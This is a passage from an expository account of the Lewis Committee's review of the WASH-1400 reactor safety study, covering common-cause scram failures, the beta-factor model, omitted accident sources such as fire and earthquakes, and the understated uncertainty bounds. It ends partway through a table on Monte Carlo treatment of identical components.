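The single figure also gave no indication of how little the team knew. Its bounds were a factor of a million apart, but Lewis and colleagues found that the final error range did not reflect this uncertainty. They called the calculation "indefensible" and criticised the NRC's staff for continuing to defend it. It attracted attention because it was so well defined mathematically, though they did not think it mattered more to the study's conclusions than other disputed steps. In arguments over engineering judgment, by contrast, neither side could prove the other wrong.

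### How the study defended its treatment

The study discussed shared causes at length, and about thirty pages on the subject appear word for word in both the Main Report and an appendix. According to the Lewis group, the study held that common cause failures should not be a separate item in the analysis. It reasoned that some of any component's failures are independent and some have shared causes, so analysts should allow for both wherever the component appears.

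Defenders of the study also argued that a shared cause can melt the core only through a sequence of failures. A fire, for instance, has to disable the cooling, and the event trees already include loss of cooling. The defenders concluded that critics who kept thinking of new "what ifs" were adding nothing.

The group accepted the logic but not the conclusion. The study had followed up only the sequences that looked reasonably likely under normal analysis. If a sequence requires four independent failures, each with a chance of one in 100, its probability is 10^-8, and an analyst might well set it aside. If one cause can produce all four failures, the sequence may be among the most likely, but the analyst would already have dropped it. The group was "unconvinced" that the study's treatment was complete. It thought the better protection was to prevent or limit events, such as fires and earthquakes,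 that can disable many systems at once.

### The relays at Kahl

There was at least some operating experience with the scram system as a whole. Before the study, estimates of how often a scram would fail ranged from General Electric's 2.4 × 10^-15 per demand to the AEC staff's 10^-3, about 400 billion times higher. Wellock reports that other experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put the figure between one in 100 and one in 10,000. Epler's estimate of about one in 1,000 allowed for shared causes such as an electrical fire or a manufacturing defect.

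A manufacturing defect had already disabled a scram system at the Kahl boiling-water reactor in Germany. Lochbaum (2018), in *Anticipated Transient Without Scram*, dates the failure to 1963. The fullest account is in the NRC's *Anticipated Transients Without Scram for Light Water Reactors* (1978), a staff report on routine disturbances in which the control rods fail to go in. General Electric had supplied the design and components of Kahl's scram system. The operators replaced all of the system's relays and tested the new ones before restarting the reactor. The relays were meant to be fail-safe. Current in a coil held the contacts closed, and any loss of current would let them spring open and trigger a scram. But the manufacturer had not properly heat-cured a protective coating. As the coils warmed up in service, the coating hardened and stuck the contacts together, so cutting the current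 would no longer cause a scram.

The operators discovered the fault in a routine test about two weeks later. The test before the restart had missed it because the relays had not been running long enough to stick. Every relay came from the same manufacturer and operated in the same way, so having several of them gave no protection. Relays of this type had a long record of success, and the trouble seems to have begun when the manufacturer moved production to another plant, where the curing process was slightly different. An analyst could hardly have foreseen this change from Kahl's wiring diagrams.

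Kahl gives a simple estimate. With one failure in 659 reactor-years of US and foreign experience, the rate is

1 / 659 = 1.5 × 10^-3 per reactor-year

If operators test the system monthly, a fault goes undetected for two weeks on average. A scram fails only if the plant needs one during that time, so the chance of failure per demand is

(1.5 × 10^-3) × (2 / 52) ≈ 6 × 10^-5

The Lewis group, which set out this calculation, noted that the result was four to five times the study's estimate. That implies a WASH-1400 figure of about 13 in a million for the scram system. The figure used in Peach Bottom's core-melt total, 1.2 in a million, is only about a tenth of that. The study gave the plant credit for automatically tripping its recirculation pumps, which reduces the reactor's power, and for operators then injecting boron to stop the reaction. That credit was also doubtful. According to the NRC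 staff, later analyses showed that manual injection was too slow and the boron system too small.

| Source of estimate | Scram failures per demand |
|---|---|
| General Electric | 2.4 × 10^-15 |
| WASH-1400 (implied by the Lewis group's comparison) | about 1.3 × 10^-5 |
| NRC staff, 1978, value used for setting requirements | 3 × 10^-5 |
| Lewis group, from the Kahl failure | 6 × 10^-5 |
| AEC staff | 10^-3 |

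The staff's 3 × 10^-5 includes an allowance for future improvements to scram systems. By standard statistics, one failure in 659 reactor-years is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about a twentieth of the central estimate to nearly five times it. WASH-1400's figure falls within that range, so the failure at Kahl does not show that the study's number for the whole scram system was wrong. But it does make General Electric's number untenable, and it shows that assuming complete independence is a poor starting point for any estimate.

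The industry's Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) wanted to leave Kahl out because the manufacturer had since corrected the defect. It counted about 110,000 scrams without a failure, some 75,000 of them in naval reactors, and estimated 3 × 10^-6 per demand. The NRC staff rejected the naval data as classified and open to misinterpretation, and found a factor-of-two error in the calculation. The staff answered the point about correction with the example of a system that can fail in ten different ways, each occurring once in 10,000 reactor-years. One of them will probably appear within the first 1,000 reactor-years. Correcting it removes only a tenth of the total failure rate, because the other nine have yet to appear.

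This is a good reply, but its strength depends on how many undiscovered ways of failing remain, and the staff admitted that nobody knew. If the defect at Kahl had been one of only two, correcting it would have halved the rate.

The two sides also disagreed about testing. EPRI credited boiling-water reactors with 100 to 200 tests a year of the scram system's electrical parts, which would shorten the time a fault could go unnoticed. The NRC staff replied that most of these tests covered single channels and did not count as tests of the whole system when the concern was a shared failure. Full tests took place once a month.

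More operating experience would not settle the matter soon. The staff calculated that, with monthly tests, it would take 58,000 reactor-years without a failure to show with even 50% confidence that scrams fail no more than once in a million demands. A fleet of 100 reactors would need 580 years to accumulate that much experience.

### Bounds instead of a single number

When data are this scarce, Lewis and colleagues preferred to give bounds rather than a single figure. The bounds have to be narrow enough to be useful, so analysts cannot assume that the failures are completely independent. Analysts can test the bounds by calculating them in several ways. They should then carry both bounds through the rest of the calculation to see whether the uncertainty affects the conclusion.

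In the scram dispute, the NRC staff put the chance of a failed scram between 10^-5 and 10^-4 per demand, and expected about six transients per reactor-year that would be serious without a scram. Together, these estimates give between 6 × 10^-5 and 6 × 10^-4 dangerous events per reactor-year. The staff had just relaxed its objective from 10^-7 to 10^-6. Even the low end of the range was 60 times the objective, so the staff could recommend further protection without settling on a single estimate.

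EPRI's own figures support the same conclusion. It expected about three serious transients per reactor-year. At 3 × 10^-6 failures per demand, that gives 9 × 10^-6 failed scrams per reactor-year, nine times the objective. At Surry and similar plants, a failed scram would probably not have pushed the reactor past the staff's safety limits. For most of the others, the case for action did not depend on which side's probability was right.

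Reactor manufacturers also argued that if shared failures were a concern at all, the problem lay in the electrical circuits, because many rod mechanisms were extremely unlikely to jam at the same time. No reactor in the staff's data had come close to such a failure. The staff nevertheless assumed that the mechanical parts were about as unreliable as the electrical ones, because the clean record was too short to show otherwise.

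Two years later, in June 1980, 76 of the 185 control rods at Browns Ferry 3 in Alabama failed to insert fully when operators scrammed the reactor. Lochbaum recounts that it took four attempts and nearly 15 minutes to get every rod in. Each rod had its own hydraulic piston, but the pistons for half of the rods discharged their water into the same pipe and tank. The generally accepted explanation is that a blockage there stopped the rods. The reactor was at only 35% power, and 109 rods had gone in. The NRC staff judged that inserting about half of the rods would almost certainly keep the pressure within limits, so this was a partial failure. But it occurred in the mechanical equipment, where the manufacturers had thought a shared failure very unlikely.

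Twice in four days in February 1983, both circuit breakers that cut power to the control rods at Salem 1 in New Jersey failed to open on an automatic signal. Opening either one would have scrammed the reactor, but poor maintenance had made both stick. Operators shut the reactor down by hand each time. The NRC adopted a rule on scram failures in June 1984, more than 15 years after Epler's warning.

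### The beta-factor model

A simpler way to allow for shared causes later became standard. In the beta-factor model, the analyst divides a component's failures into those that affect it alone and those whose cause disables every component in the group. The Greek letter β stands for the second part as a fraction of the total. If each component fails with probability *Q*, the chance that all *n* of them fail is approximately

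β*Q* + [(1 − β)*Q*]^*n*

Take two breakers like Salem's, and suppose for illustration that each fails once in 1,000 demands. Independence gives 10^-6 for both. If a tenth of the failures have a shared cause, the formula gives

(0.1 × 10^-3) + (0.9 × 10^-3)² ≈ 10^-4 + 8 × 10^-7 ≈ 10^-4

or about 100 times as much. Nearly all of this comes from the first term, which does not depend on the number of breakers. A third breaker of the same kind would improve the result by less than 1%. To do better, the plant has to reduce β, for example by using equipment of a different design or from a different manufacturer. The NRC staff thought that diversity of this sort would most probably have prevented the failure at Kahl.

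For the three control rods, with *Q* = 10^-4 and β = 0.01, the formula gives 10^-6, the study's upper bound. The team had therefore in effect already made a beta-factor estimate, using a value of β for which it claimed some evidence. It then reduced that estimate a thousandfold by averaging it with a figure that assumed β was zero.

β is practical because analysts can estimate it from past failures, without waiting for a whole system to fail. For example, they can collect 200 failures of similar valves and count how many belonged to events that disabled a complete set. The NRC and EPRI, opponents in the scram dispute, later jointly sponsored a guide to such methods, Pickard, Lowe, and Garrick's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies*.

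The model is still crude because it assumes that a shared cause disables either the whole group or none of it. That is reasonable for two breakers but a poor fit for Browns Ferry 3, where fewer than half of the rods stuck. More detailed models use separate fractions for failures of two components, three components and so on, which take more data to estimate. The value of β also usually comes from other plants and other equipment. If a manufacturer has just moved production and changed how it cures a coating, the old records will not show that β for the new relays has risen.

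## Accidents left out: fire, earthquake and human error

A fault tree or event tree contains only what analysts put into it, so an accident they leave out adds nothing to the total risk, as if it could never happen. Lewis and colleagues called this the problem of completeness. They accepted that nobody can list every possible accident in a nuclear plant. An analyst can instead try to show, with reasonable assurance, that the missing accidents add only a little to the total. The group counted an omission as significant if it would change the overall risk by a factor of two or more.

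Another 50 core melts per million reactor-years would double the study's figure. Many small omissions could add up to that much. Five hundred neglected sequences would be enough if each had a frequency of one in 10 million per reactor-year. Rasmussen's team said that the improbable sequences it had set aside contributed little even when added together. The Lewis group had no reason to doubt this, but had not checked it.

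The team defended its coverage in the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (1975), the appendix that answered its critics. Twelve experienced analysts had drawn the fault trees, a typical accident sequence included several thousand components, and the team had compared the trees with failure reports from working reactors. The team also argued that many safety systems already had a calculated failure probability of around one in 100, so an overlooked fault would have to be fairly common to make much difference to them. The probability was that high partly because the trees included human error and maintenance. A component out of service for one hour a week, for example, is unavailable 0.6% of the time, which is 60 times the one-in-10,000 chance of a typical hardware fault.

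This is a good answer for faults inside a single system, but it does not help with an event that disables several systems together or starts an accident in a way nobody listed.

The reviewers disagreed about how much the study might have missed. Some had a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up. Others pointed out that in the three years since the final report, analysts had recalculated several sequences without finding a new one that doubled or tripled the risk. US reactors had also run for several hundred reactor-years, long enough for milder forms of an important missing accident to have occurred. Nobody had recognised one, except possibly the 1975 fire at Browns Ferry. These reviewers concluded that the missing accidents might add a small amount to the study's risk figure, or at most multiply it by a small number, but would not raise it tenfold.

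A rough calculation shows how strong that argument is. Suppose a missing type of accident would double the core-melt rate, and that one in 100 such events leads to a melt. The milder events would then occur about once in 200 reactor-years, so 300 reactor-years should have produced one or two, with a 22% chance of none. An omission ten times as large should have produced about 15, which would have been very hard to miss. Experience is therefore decent evidence against a tenfold error but weak evidence against a doubling. If one event in ten leads to a melt, as might happen when a shared cause disables most of the safeguards at once, even the tenfold omission would have produced only one or two milder events.

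Frank von Hippel disagreed with the more confident view. This was consistent with his doubt that the method could show a core-melt rate far below the upper limit set by operating experience. Reactors had run for 300 reactor-years without a melt, which put that limit at about one in 100 per reactor-year. The study's estimate was 200 times lower, and only its calculation supported the difference.

### Whether people notice a missing branch

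Reviewers are supposed to catch omissions, but they usually start from the analysts' fault tree. In a 1978 paper, later reprinted as *Fault Trees* (2012), the psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested how well people notice omissions. Their tree showed reasons why a car might fail to start, such as a flat battery or a defective fuel system, with a last branch for "all other problems". Some people estimated how many of 100 failures belonged to each branch of the full tree, and others did the same with a tree that lacked three of the main branches.

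Anyone who noticed the omission should have assigned the missing cases to "all other problems". Judging by the answers to the full tree, that branch should have received about 47 cases in 100, but it received 14. Professional mechanics did better, but still assigned it about 22 cases instead of 44. The abstract of *Fault Trees* describes people as "quite insensitive" to what was missing. People also judged a subject to be more important when its branch was split into two, although the causes were the same.

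Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations: the missing causes may not come to mind, people may be unsure which causes belong under which branch, or they may trust the tree because it seems to come from a credible source. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* confirmed in a further experiment that people who knew more about the subject made smaller errors but still did not adjust fully.

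These experiments were short and used a familiar machine. Rasmussen's analysts spent years on their trees and visited the plants, so the effect may have differed in size for them. Readers of the finished report were more like the mechanics in the experiments, since they had expert knowledge and a detailed diagram drawn by someone else. The experiments suggest that these readers would have underestimated how much the diagram left out.

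### The fire at Browns Ferry

On 22 March 1975, seven months after the draft report appeared, workers at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama were sealing air leaks around electrical cables where they passed through a wall. One of them held a candle near a gap to check for a draught. The draught pulled the flame into the foam sealant, which caught fire. The fire spread along the cables into the Unit 1 reactor building and burned for about seven hours.

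Operators shut down both of the plant's working reactors. Unit 2 suffered much less damage, but at Unit 1 the fire disabled the normal system for removing decay heat and the high-pressure emergency cooling. The operators had to replace the water that was boiling away. Most of the remaining pumps could deliver water only if reactor pressure was below about 350 pounds per square inch, but without a way to release steam, the pressure would climb to about 1,000.

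The operators could lower the pressure by opening relief valves, which send steam into the pool of water in the containment. Seven of the eleven valves failed early in the fire. The operators used the other four to bring the pressure down and supplied water with a pump from the plant's ordinary steam cycle. After five and a half hours they lost control of those four. The pressure rose, and the only pump still adding water was a small one meant for the control-rod drives, and it could not have kept up for long. The staff regained control of the relief valves in a little under four hours, and the reactor cooled down safely. Lewis and colleagues called the fire the most serious accident at a US commercial water-cooled reactor up to that time.

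Rasmussen's team had considered large electrical fires before the draft but had not calculated their risk. The team judged that a fire was unlikely to start in or near the room where the cables came together, that the staff would put it out before it spread far, and that the separation of cables would protect the backup systems. All three assumptions failed at Browns Ferry, where the fire started in that area, the staff did not use water on it early on, and the plant had broken the rules on separating cables. The assumptions were reasonable for a plant built and run as designed, but nobody had checked whether Browns Ferry met that condition.

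### The one-in-300 estimate

The Environmental Protection Agency raised the fire in its comments on the draft, and the team added a calculation to the final report. It took the start of the fire as given and asked how likely a core melt had been. The greatest danger would have come from losing the last four relief valves earlier, when decay heat was higher and the water was boiling away faster. In that case the operators would have had about two hours to find more water or restore the valves. The team combined four failures:

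| Failure | Probability |
|---|---|
| Staff do not restart a steam-driven cooling pump in time | 0.4 |
| Staff do not open a bypass to increase the flow from the control-rod pump | 0.3 |
| Staff do not restore the boron system's pumps, which could also add water | 0.4 |
| The relief valves fail early and staff do not restore them | 0.06 |

Multiplying these gives 0.003, or about one in 300. The industry had seen one such fire in about 200 reactor-years, so the team put the frequency of core melts from fire at about 10^-5 per reactor-year. This was a fifth of the team's total for all other causes, and the team concluded that fire did not change its overall result.

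The relief-valve figure was itself a product:

[1 − exp(−5.5/5.5)] × exp(−2/3.8) × 0.16 = 0.63 × 0.59 × 0.16 ≈ 0.06

The 0.63 is the chance that the last four valves would fail before five and a half hours. The 0.59 is the chance that a repair that took 3.8 hours in the real fire would take more than two hours. The 0.16 covers a failure to repair the other seven valves or a failure of the compressed-air tanks that worked the valve controls.

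The team calculated the 0.63 from an exponential distribution, which describes something that is equally likely to fail in any hour, however long it has already run. It set the average life of the valves to the only value it had, the five and a half hours they had lasted. The chance of failing before the average life is 1 − exp(−1), or 63%. The formula would have given the same result if the valves had lasted five minutes or five weeks, so the 63% reflects the choice of distribution and not the reliability of relief valves.

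Lewis and colleagues pointed out that the valves had not failed at random. They ran on compressed air from a shared tank, and the operators had used up the air by opening them repeatedly to keep the pressure down. The group compared the calculation to predicting how far a car will go on a tank of petrol. If the car has travelled 250 miles on one full tank, the same formula gives it a chance of exp(−2), or about 14% (the group wrote 15%), of travelling 500 miles on the next. To estimate when the valves might have failed, an analyst needed to know how much air the tank held and how fast the operators were using it.

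The error made the figure meaningless but had a limited effect on the answer. If early failure had been certain, the one in 300 would have become about one in 200, and if it had been impossible, this route to a melt would not have existed.

The repair times mattered more. The team also used exponential distributions for these, although the group objected that a repair always takes some minimum time. When the team multiplied several of its assumed times by 1.5, the chance of a melt rose to about one in 100, and fire caused as many melts per year as all other causes combined. Dividing the times by 1.5 gave a chance of one in 2,500.

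Multiplying the repair probabilities also assumed that each job would succeed or fail independently of the others. The team argued that there were enough staff to work in several places at once, but a single obstacle, such as smoke or a loss of power, could have delayed every job. The chance that all three attempts to add water would fail is about 0.05 if they were independent. If one obstacle had decided the outcome of all three, that chance would have been about 0.3, making the final answer roughly six times higher.

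The group declined to choose between one in 300 and other people's estimates. It thought it made sense to call the fire a "near miss" only if chance had played a large part in the outcome. A meteorite that lands within a hundred yards of someone is a near miss because it could have landed anywhere, but a car that passes within five feet on a two-way street usually is not, because its driver is steering it. The group found few random elements at Browns Ferry and said none of them dominated.

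This objection applies if the calculation is meant to describe that day. A regulator also needs to know what the next fire might do, which depends on its location, its size and the skill of the staff, and these vary. The team admitted that its analysis followed one particular fire and might have limited application. To estimate the risk from fires in general, it would have needed to work out how often they start in each part of a plant, how they spread, and which cables they would destroy.

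### Earthquakes

The study did analyse earthquakes and concluded that they added little to the risk, on the grounds that a severe earthquake was unlikely at any given site and that a plant built to withstand earthquakes would probably survive one.

Lewis and colleagues found two mistakes in the second step. The team had concluded that at least two safety systems would have to fail before the core melted, but it forgot to allow for the number of possible pairs. Suppose the failure of any two out of ten systems would melt the core, and each pair has a one-in-10,000 chance of failing together. Ten systems make 45 pairs, so the chance that at least one pair fails could be as high as 45 in 10,000. The team also used its square-root method to estimate how often two systems would fail together. Near-independence is an especially poor assumption here because an earthquake shakes the whole plant at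 once.

Another weakness was treating a large earthquake as a single point at the nearest part of a fault. Large earthquakes release energy along a long stretch of the fault and shake a much wider area than small ones, although the peak acceleration rises surprisingly slowly with magnitude. In August 1978, a month before the group reported, an earthquake of magnitude 5.1 produced accelerations more than a fifth that of gravity at Lewis's own house, about 10 kilometres from the epicentre, but people 20 kilometres farther away hardly felt it.

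In *Some Probabilistic Aspects of the Seismic Risk of Nuclear Reactors* (1976), Hsieh and Okrent, at the University of California, Los Angeles, concluded, contrary to the study, that earthquakes might contribute significantly to the risk. They based this on calculations of how a plant would respond to different levels of shaking, allowing for mistakes in its design and construction. Such mistakes can remove much of the safety margin that engineers believe a structure has. The Lewis group thought this the most detailed work on the subject but did not say that it was right. In the group's view, no analysis was yet good enough to settle the question.

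### Human error and human rescue

People can start an accident, as the worker with the candle did, or leave equipment disabled after maintenance. Once an accident is under way, they can worsen it by mistake, or stop it by following a procedure or improvising. Rasmussen's team included many of these actions in its trees and showed more clearly than anyone before how much they mattered.

The data on human error were weak, and many came from other industries. The group thought it right to use them, since people in other complex systems make similar mistakes. Timing was harder to represent. An operator may have only a few minutes to take an action that will help, and a yes-or-no branch does not easily capture that. Where the team could not draw a detailed enough tree, it used expert opinion instead.

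None of the reviewers specialized in human error. They consulted several experts, who seemed to agree that the study's estimates were well done, but nobody had reviewed them thoroughly. The group was surprised that so few critics had commented on a subject so central to the result. It could suggest no specific improvement to the method, and it could not tell whether the estimates were as accurate as the study claimed its overall result to be.

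The Lewis Committee thought the study had quite probably underrated the ability of trained staff to control an accident, because an event tree has no branch for a solution that someone invents on the spot. This would make the calculated risk too high. The study might also have overlooked accidents in which human error had serious consequences, which would make the calculated risk too low. The committee admitted that it had no numbers to support these judgments, and it saw no easy way to balance the two effects.

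The team made an exception in the Browns Ferry calculation and gave the staff credit for improvising. Without credit for the three possible ways of adding water, the chance of a melt would have been 0.06 instead of 0.003. At one fire per 200 reactor-years, that gives 3 × 10^-4 melts per reactor-year, six times the study's total for all other causes. With the credit, fire added only a fifth to that total. The conclusion that fire was a minor risk therefore depended on estimates of how quickly the staff could make repairs, which they had not needed to finish.

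### Design defects and sabotage

Failure rates come from equipment that mostly works as designed. A design defect can stay hidden until unusual conditions reveal it, and then the equipment is almost certain to fail. Lewis and colleagues gave the example of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, which twisted itself apart in a moderate wind. No one could have predicted that collapse from records of worn cables and broken bolts on other bridges. They also cited the DC-10 airliner. When a baggage door failed, the drop in pressure buckled a part of the structure that carried the hydraulic lines, so one fault damaged systems with no obvious connection to it.

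The group listed similar problems at reactors, including Surry, one of the two plants Rasmussen's team had analysed. By the end of 1977, engineers had found that some of Surry's emergency pumps would have less water pressure at their inlets than the manufacturer required. At various plants, electrical equipment inside the containment could not adequately withstand the heat and steam of a loss-of-coolant accident. Cracks were also appearing in steam generator tubes at Surry 2 and elsewhere. If several tubes broke during a loss of coolant, the emergency cooling could become ineffective. The group did not know how much such defects added to the chance of a core melt, but called them a fact of life for a large, complex system.

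The study deliberately left out sabotage, and the reviewers agreed because nobody could estimate its probability with any confidence. A saboteur chooses when and where to act and may look for the plant's weakest point, so past failure rates are a poor guide. The study argued that thick walls, backup cooling and automatic shutdown also make sabotage harder, and that its consequences should be no worse than those of the worst accident. The reviewers added that a saboteur could force an expensive shutdown much more easily than melt the core.

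These arguments put a limit on the possible harm but are little help in estimating how often anyone will attempt sabotage. The group still considered sabotage an important issue, and it thought that countries where conventional war was possible should design and place their reactors differently. Leaving out a risk because it cannot be estimated is reasonable if readers know that the total covers accidents only, but the omission is no reason to treat the risk as small.

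Fires, earthquakes, design defects and sabotage all add to the risk, so leaving them out or underestimating them makes the calculated total too low. The main omission that made the total too high was human improvisation. The Lewis Committee thought that the study team, out of habits formed in regulation, had often chosen cautious values for uncertain quantities, which would also make the total too high. The committee could not compare the sizes of these errors, which is one reason it could not say whether the study's core-melt probability was too high or too low.

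### Fire and earthquakes in a later study

The NRC's *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), often called NUREG-1150, reanalysed Surry and Peach Bottom and included fires and earthquakes at both. It gave two results for earthquakes because two organisations, EPRI and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had published different estimates of how often strong shaking would occur. The figures below are means for severe core damage, a slightly broader category than core melt.

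| Cause | Surry, per million reactor-years | Peach Bottom, per million reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment failure and human error within the plant | 40 | 4.5 |
| Fire | 11 | 20 |
| Earthquake, using EPRI's estimates | 25 | 3 |
| Earthquake, using Livermore's estimates | 120 | 77 |

With EPRI's estimates, fire and earthquakes made up almost half of the total at Surry and about five-sixths at Peach Bottom. With Livermore's, they made up about three-quarters at Surry and nearly all at Peach Bottom. The shares at Peach Bottom were so large partly because the estimate for other causes had fallen so far since 1975.

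Rasmussen's team had estimated the fire risk at 10 per million, close to the later figure for Surry and half the one for Peach Bottom. Given how the team had treated the valves and the repairs, much of this agreement was luck. Its conclusion about earthquakes held up less well. Even the lower estimate of the earthquake risk at Surry was half of the study's core-melt total for that plant.

The earthquake results also show how much a mean can depend on unlikely but extreme possibilities. At Peach Bottom, Livermore's mean was about 25 times EPRI's, but its median was only about six times EPRI's. Both calculations used the same model of the plant, so the difference came from how often each organisation expected strong earthquakes in the eastern United States, and more detailed event trees could not have resolved it.

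## How wide the uncertainty should have been

WASH-1400 estimated the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor-year, with a range from a fifth of that estimate to five times it. Lewis and colleagues were certain that this range was too narrow, but they could not tell whether the central estimate was too high or too low. In the chapter on statistics, they wrote only that a factor of 5 was too small. In the list of findings, which dealt with individual accident sequences, they used stronger words and called the error bounds in general "greatly understated". They did not propose a replacement for the factor of 5, explaining that they could not produce one in the time they had.

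The committee's criticism left open whether reactors were safer or more dangerous than Rasmussen's team had claimed, though some people took it to mean they were more dangerous. On The MacNeil/Lehrer Report in January 1979, Robert MacNeil asked Lewis whether nuclear power was less safe than people had thought. Lewis said no, only that "we're not as clear about the safety of nuclear power as we were". He agreed that the study's results might be right even though nobody could measure whether they were. He complained that the team had looked for more precise numbers than its data and statistical tools allowed. Morris Udall, the congressman who had asked for the review, said on the same programme that nuclear power might be safer or less safe than the study had indicated.

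Henry Kendall, a physicist and a critic of the industry, drew a harsher conclusion. He said the review had "essentially" demolished the claim that reactors were proven safe. With so much uncertainty, he said, nobody could rule out that they were unsafe, though he added that they might not be. His point follows from the finding, because a wider range includes higher rates, but it also includes lower ones. If the uncertainty factor were 20, a core melt could be as frequent as one in 1,000 reactor-years or as rare as one in 400,000.

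The notes to the study's graphs give some reason to doubt the factor of 5. The team put the uncertainty in the frequency of the largest recorded natural and man-made disasters at a factor of 5 upwards and 20 downwards, but used 5 in both directions for reactor accidents, none of which had happened. A wide range is right for the recorded disasters, because a single record-breaking flood or explosion is little evidence of how often to expect another. It is hard to see why the range should be narrower for the calculated frequency of an event nobody had observed.

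### Where the missing uncertainty came from

Uncertainty builds up as a calculation proceeds. If an analyst multiplies several independent quantities, each with a log-normal distribution and an uncertainty factor *k*, the factor for the product follows from

ln(*k*_total) = √[(ln *k*₁)² + (ln *k*₂)² + …]

If three quantities are uncertain by factors of 3, 3 and 10, their product is uncertain by a factor of 16. If the analyst enters the third as a fixed number, the factor drops to 4.7. The central estimate is the same either way, so a reader who sees only the result cannot tell that the third quantity's uncertainty was left out.

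Rasmussen's team carried many of its uncertainties through to the final results, but Lewis and colleagues found some that it had not, including those in the failure of control rods in boiling-water reactors, some of the ways a containment can fail, and the biological effects of radiation. The bounds for control-rod failure were a factor of a million apart, and the team had replaced them with their midpoint.

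Many of the inputs were also more uncertain than they looked, because they were based on little data. In some cases the team had derived a whole distribution from a few data points. Uncertainty about a failure rate grows quickly as the number of recorded failures falls. If a type of valve has failed ten times in a known period of service, the top of the standard 90% range for its failure rate is about three times the bottom. With three failures the ratio is about nine, and with one failure it is about 90.

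Those ranges allow only for chance. Applying records from coal-fired plants to a reactor accident adds more uncertainty. The group accepted that borrowing such records was the best the team could do, and better than relying on nuclear experience alone. But it objected that the team had not carried the resulting uncertainty through the whole calculation. It suggested re-estimating the failure rates of pipes in particular, since the distribution of those rates covered several orders of magnitude.

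A Monte Carlo calculation does not normally capture the uncertainty that comes from the choice of model, because it varies the input values but not the equations. One example is the team's choice of an exponential distribution for the life of the relief valves in the Browns Ferry fire. The group thought that most reasonable models would give broadly similar answers, and it did not object to using one if the analysts estimated and stated the resulting uncertainty. The team often did not make clear whether its figures were measurements, opinions or model results. The group called this "quite annoying to the reader", and it also made the uncertainty harder to judge.

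Later guidance from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission distinguishes uncertainty about parameters, models, and completeness, meaning what the analysis leaves out. Drawing failure rates at random addresses only parameter uncertainty, so the calculation can give a narrow range even when flawed models or omissions cause large errors.

The team's use of log-normal distributions mattered less than critics supposed. The team fitted them to nearly all its data and assumed them where it had none. Lewis and colleagues found that some of the data did not look log-normal at all, and that in some fits every data point lay on the same side of the curve. But they had seen no fit that put a value off by more than a factor of 2, or at most 3, and they accepted the log-normal as an adequate summary of most of the data. Even if a separate error of a factor of 3 applied to the final result, combining it with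 the study's factor of 5 using the formula above would give only a factor of 7.

"Smoothing" between release categories also had a small effect. Where a category had little probability of its own, most of its final figure came from neighbouring categories, so the figure's stated precision no longer meant much. The group said there would have been "an outcry" if smoothing had lowered the estimated risk instead of raising it.

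### From two reactors to 100

The team studied two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others without adding any uncertainty for differences between the reactors. It did allow for local populations and weather, but these affect how much harm a release does, not how likely a plant is to have an accident.

Lewis and colleagues gave one example of how much the equipment could matter. Peach Bottom had an automatic trip for its recirculation pumps, which cut the calculated chance of a core melt after a failed scram by a factor of 10. Many other boiling-water reactors lacked this trip in 1975, and some still did in 1978. Without it, the contribution from failed scrams would have risen from about 10 core melts per million reactor-years to about 100. The plant's total would have risen from about 30 to about 120, a fourfold increase that would have taken up most of the factor of 5.

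Differences between plants also affect the average. Suppose 90 reactors each have a rate of 50 core melts per million reactor-years, and ten neglected ones each have a rate of 500. The average is 95, nearly twice the typical rate, and the ten neglected plants account for more than half of the expected melts. Two plants chosen at random from this fleet would probably both be among the 90 with the lower rate.

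Even detailed studies of every plant leave uncertainty if the analysts use different methods. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that Kendall helped to found, later criticised the NRC for requiring owners to calculate accident probabilities without setting minimum standards for the work. It said the results varied widely for virtually identical designs, such as Wolf Creek in Kansas and Callaway in Missouri. Some of the variation between published estimates therefore comes from differences between analysts. Rasmussen's team had a single set of analysts, so it could not have measured this source of error.

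### Why the width matters even if the median is right

The table shows how much a wider range raises the mean of a log-normal distribution when the median stays at the study's 5 × 10^-5. The last column gives the average time between core melts in a fleet of 100 reactors.

| Uncertainty factor | 90% range per reactor-year | Mean per reactor-year | Years between melts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 × 10^-5 to 2.5 × 10^-4 | 8 × 10^-5 | about 120 |
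| 10 | 5 × 10^-6 to 5 × 10^-4 | 1.3 × 10^-4 | about 75 |
| 20 | 2.5 × 10^-6 to 1 × 10^-3 | 2.6 × 10^-4 | about 38 |

Widening the uncertainty factor from 5 to 20 roughly triples the mean. Anyone deciding how many accidents to plan for, or how much insurance to buy, needs the mean. The Lewis group did not say that the risk was understated, but if the median was about right, its finding implies a higher expected number of accidents.

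The mean also has drawbacks. With a factor of 20, there is an 82% chance that the true rate is below the mean, and more than half of the mean's value comes from the top 5% of the distribution, compared with a quarter when the factor is 5. Analysts know least about this upper tail, and a different choice of distribution could change it a great deal. Reporting the median with a realistic range gives the tail less weight, but adding up expected harm still requires the mean.

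Critics objected to the study's use of medians. Lewis and colleagues thought this "should not have been a major issue", because a reader who knows the median and width of a log-normal distribution can work out the mean. The analyst can therefore report either one, as long as it is clearly labelled. They blamed the confusion on poor explanation rather than on a statistical error.

That answer is mathematically correct, but it assumes the reader knows the right width. A reader who converted the study's median to a mean using its stated factor of 5 would have multiplied by 1.6. If the proper factor was 20, the multiplier should have been 5.2. The group had just concluded that the stated width was wrong, so readers could not reliably recover the mean from the published figures.

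### Shared ignorance about identical parts

*Pitfalls in Risk Calculations*, a 1981 paper by the risk assessment specialists George Apostolakis and Stan Kaplan, describes another way to calculate too narrow a range of uncertainty, which can occur when a system has identical components whose failure rate is uncertain. Suppose a system fails only if two valves of the same make both fail. The valves have no shared cause of failure, so if the analyst knew their failure probability *q*, the chance of losing both would be *q*². But the analyst knows *q* only roughly, and if it is higher than expected, it is higher for both valves.

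In a Monte Carlo calculation, the computer should therefore draw one value of *q* on each run and use it for both valves. If it draws a separate value for each, a high value for one will often meet a low value for the other, and the errors partly cancel. Take a median of one failure in 1,000 demands, with an uncertainty factor of 10:

| Method | Median chance that both fail | Mean | Uncertainty factor |
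|---|---|---|---|
| A separate draw for each valve | 1 × 10^-6 | 7 × 10^-6 | 26 |
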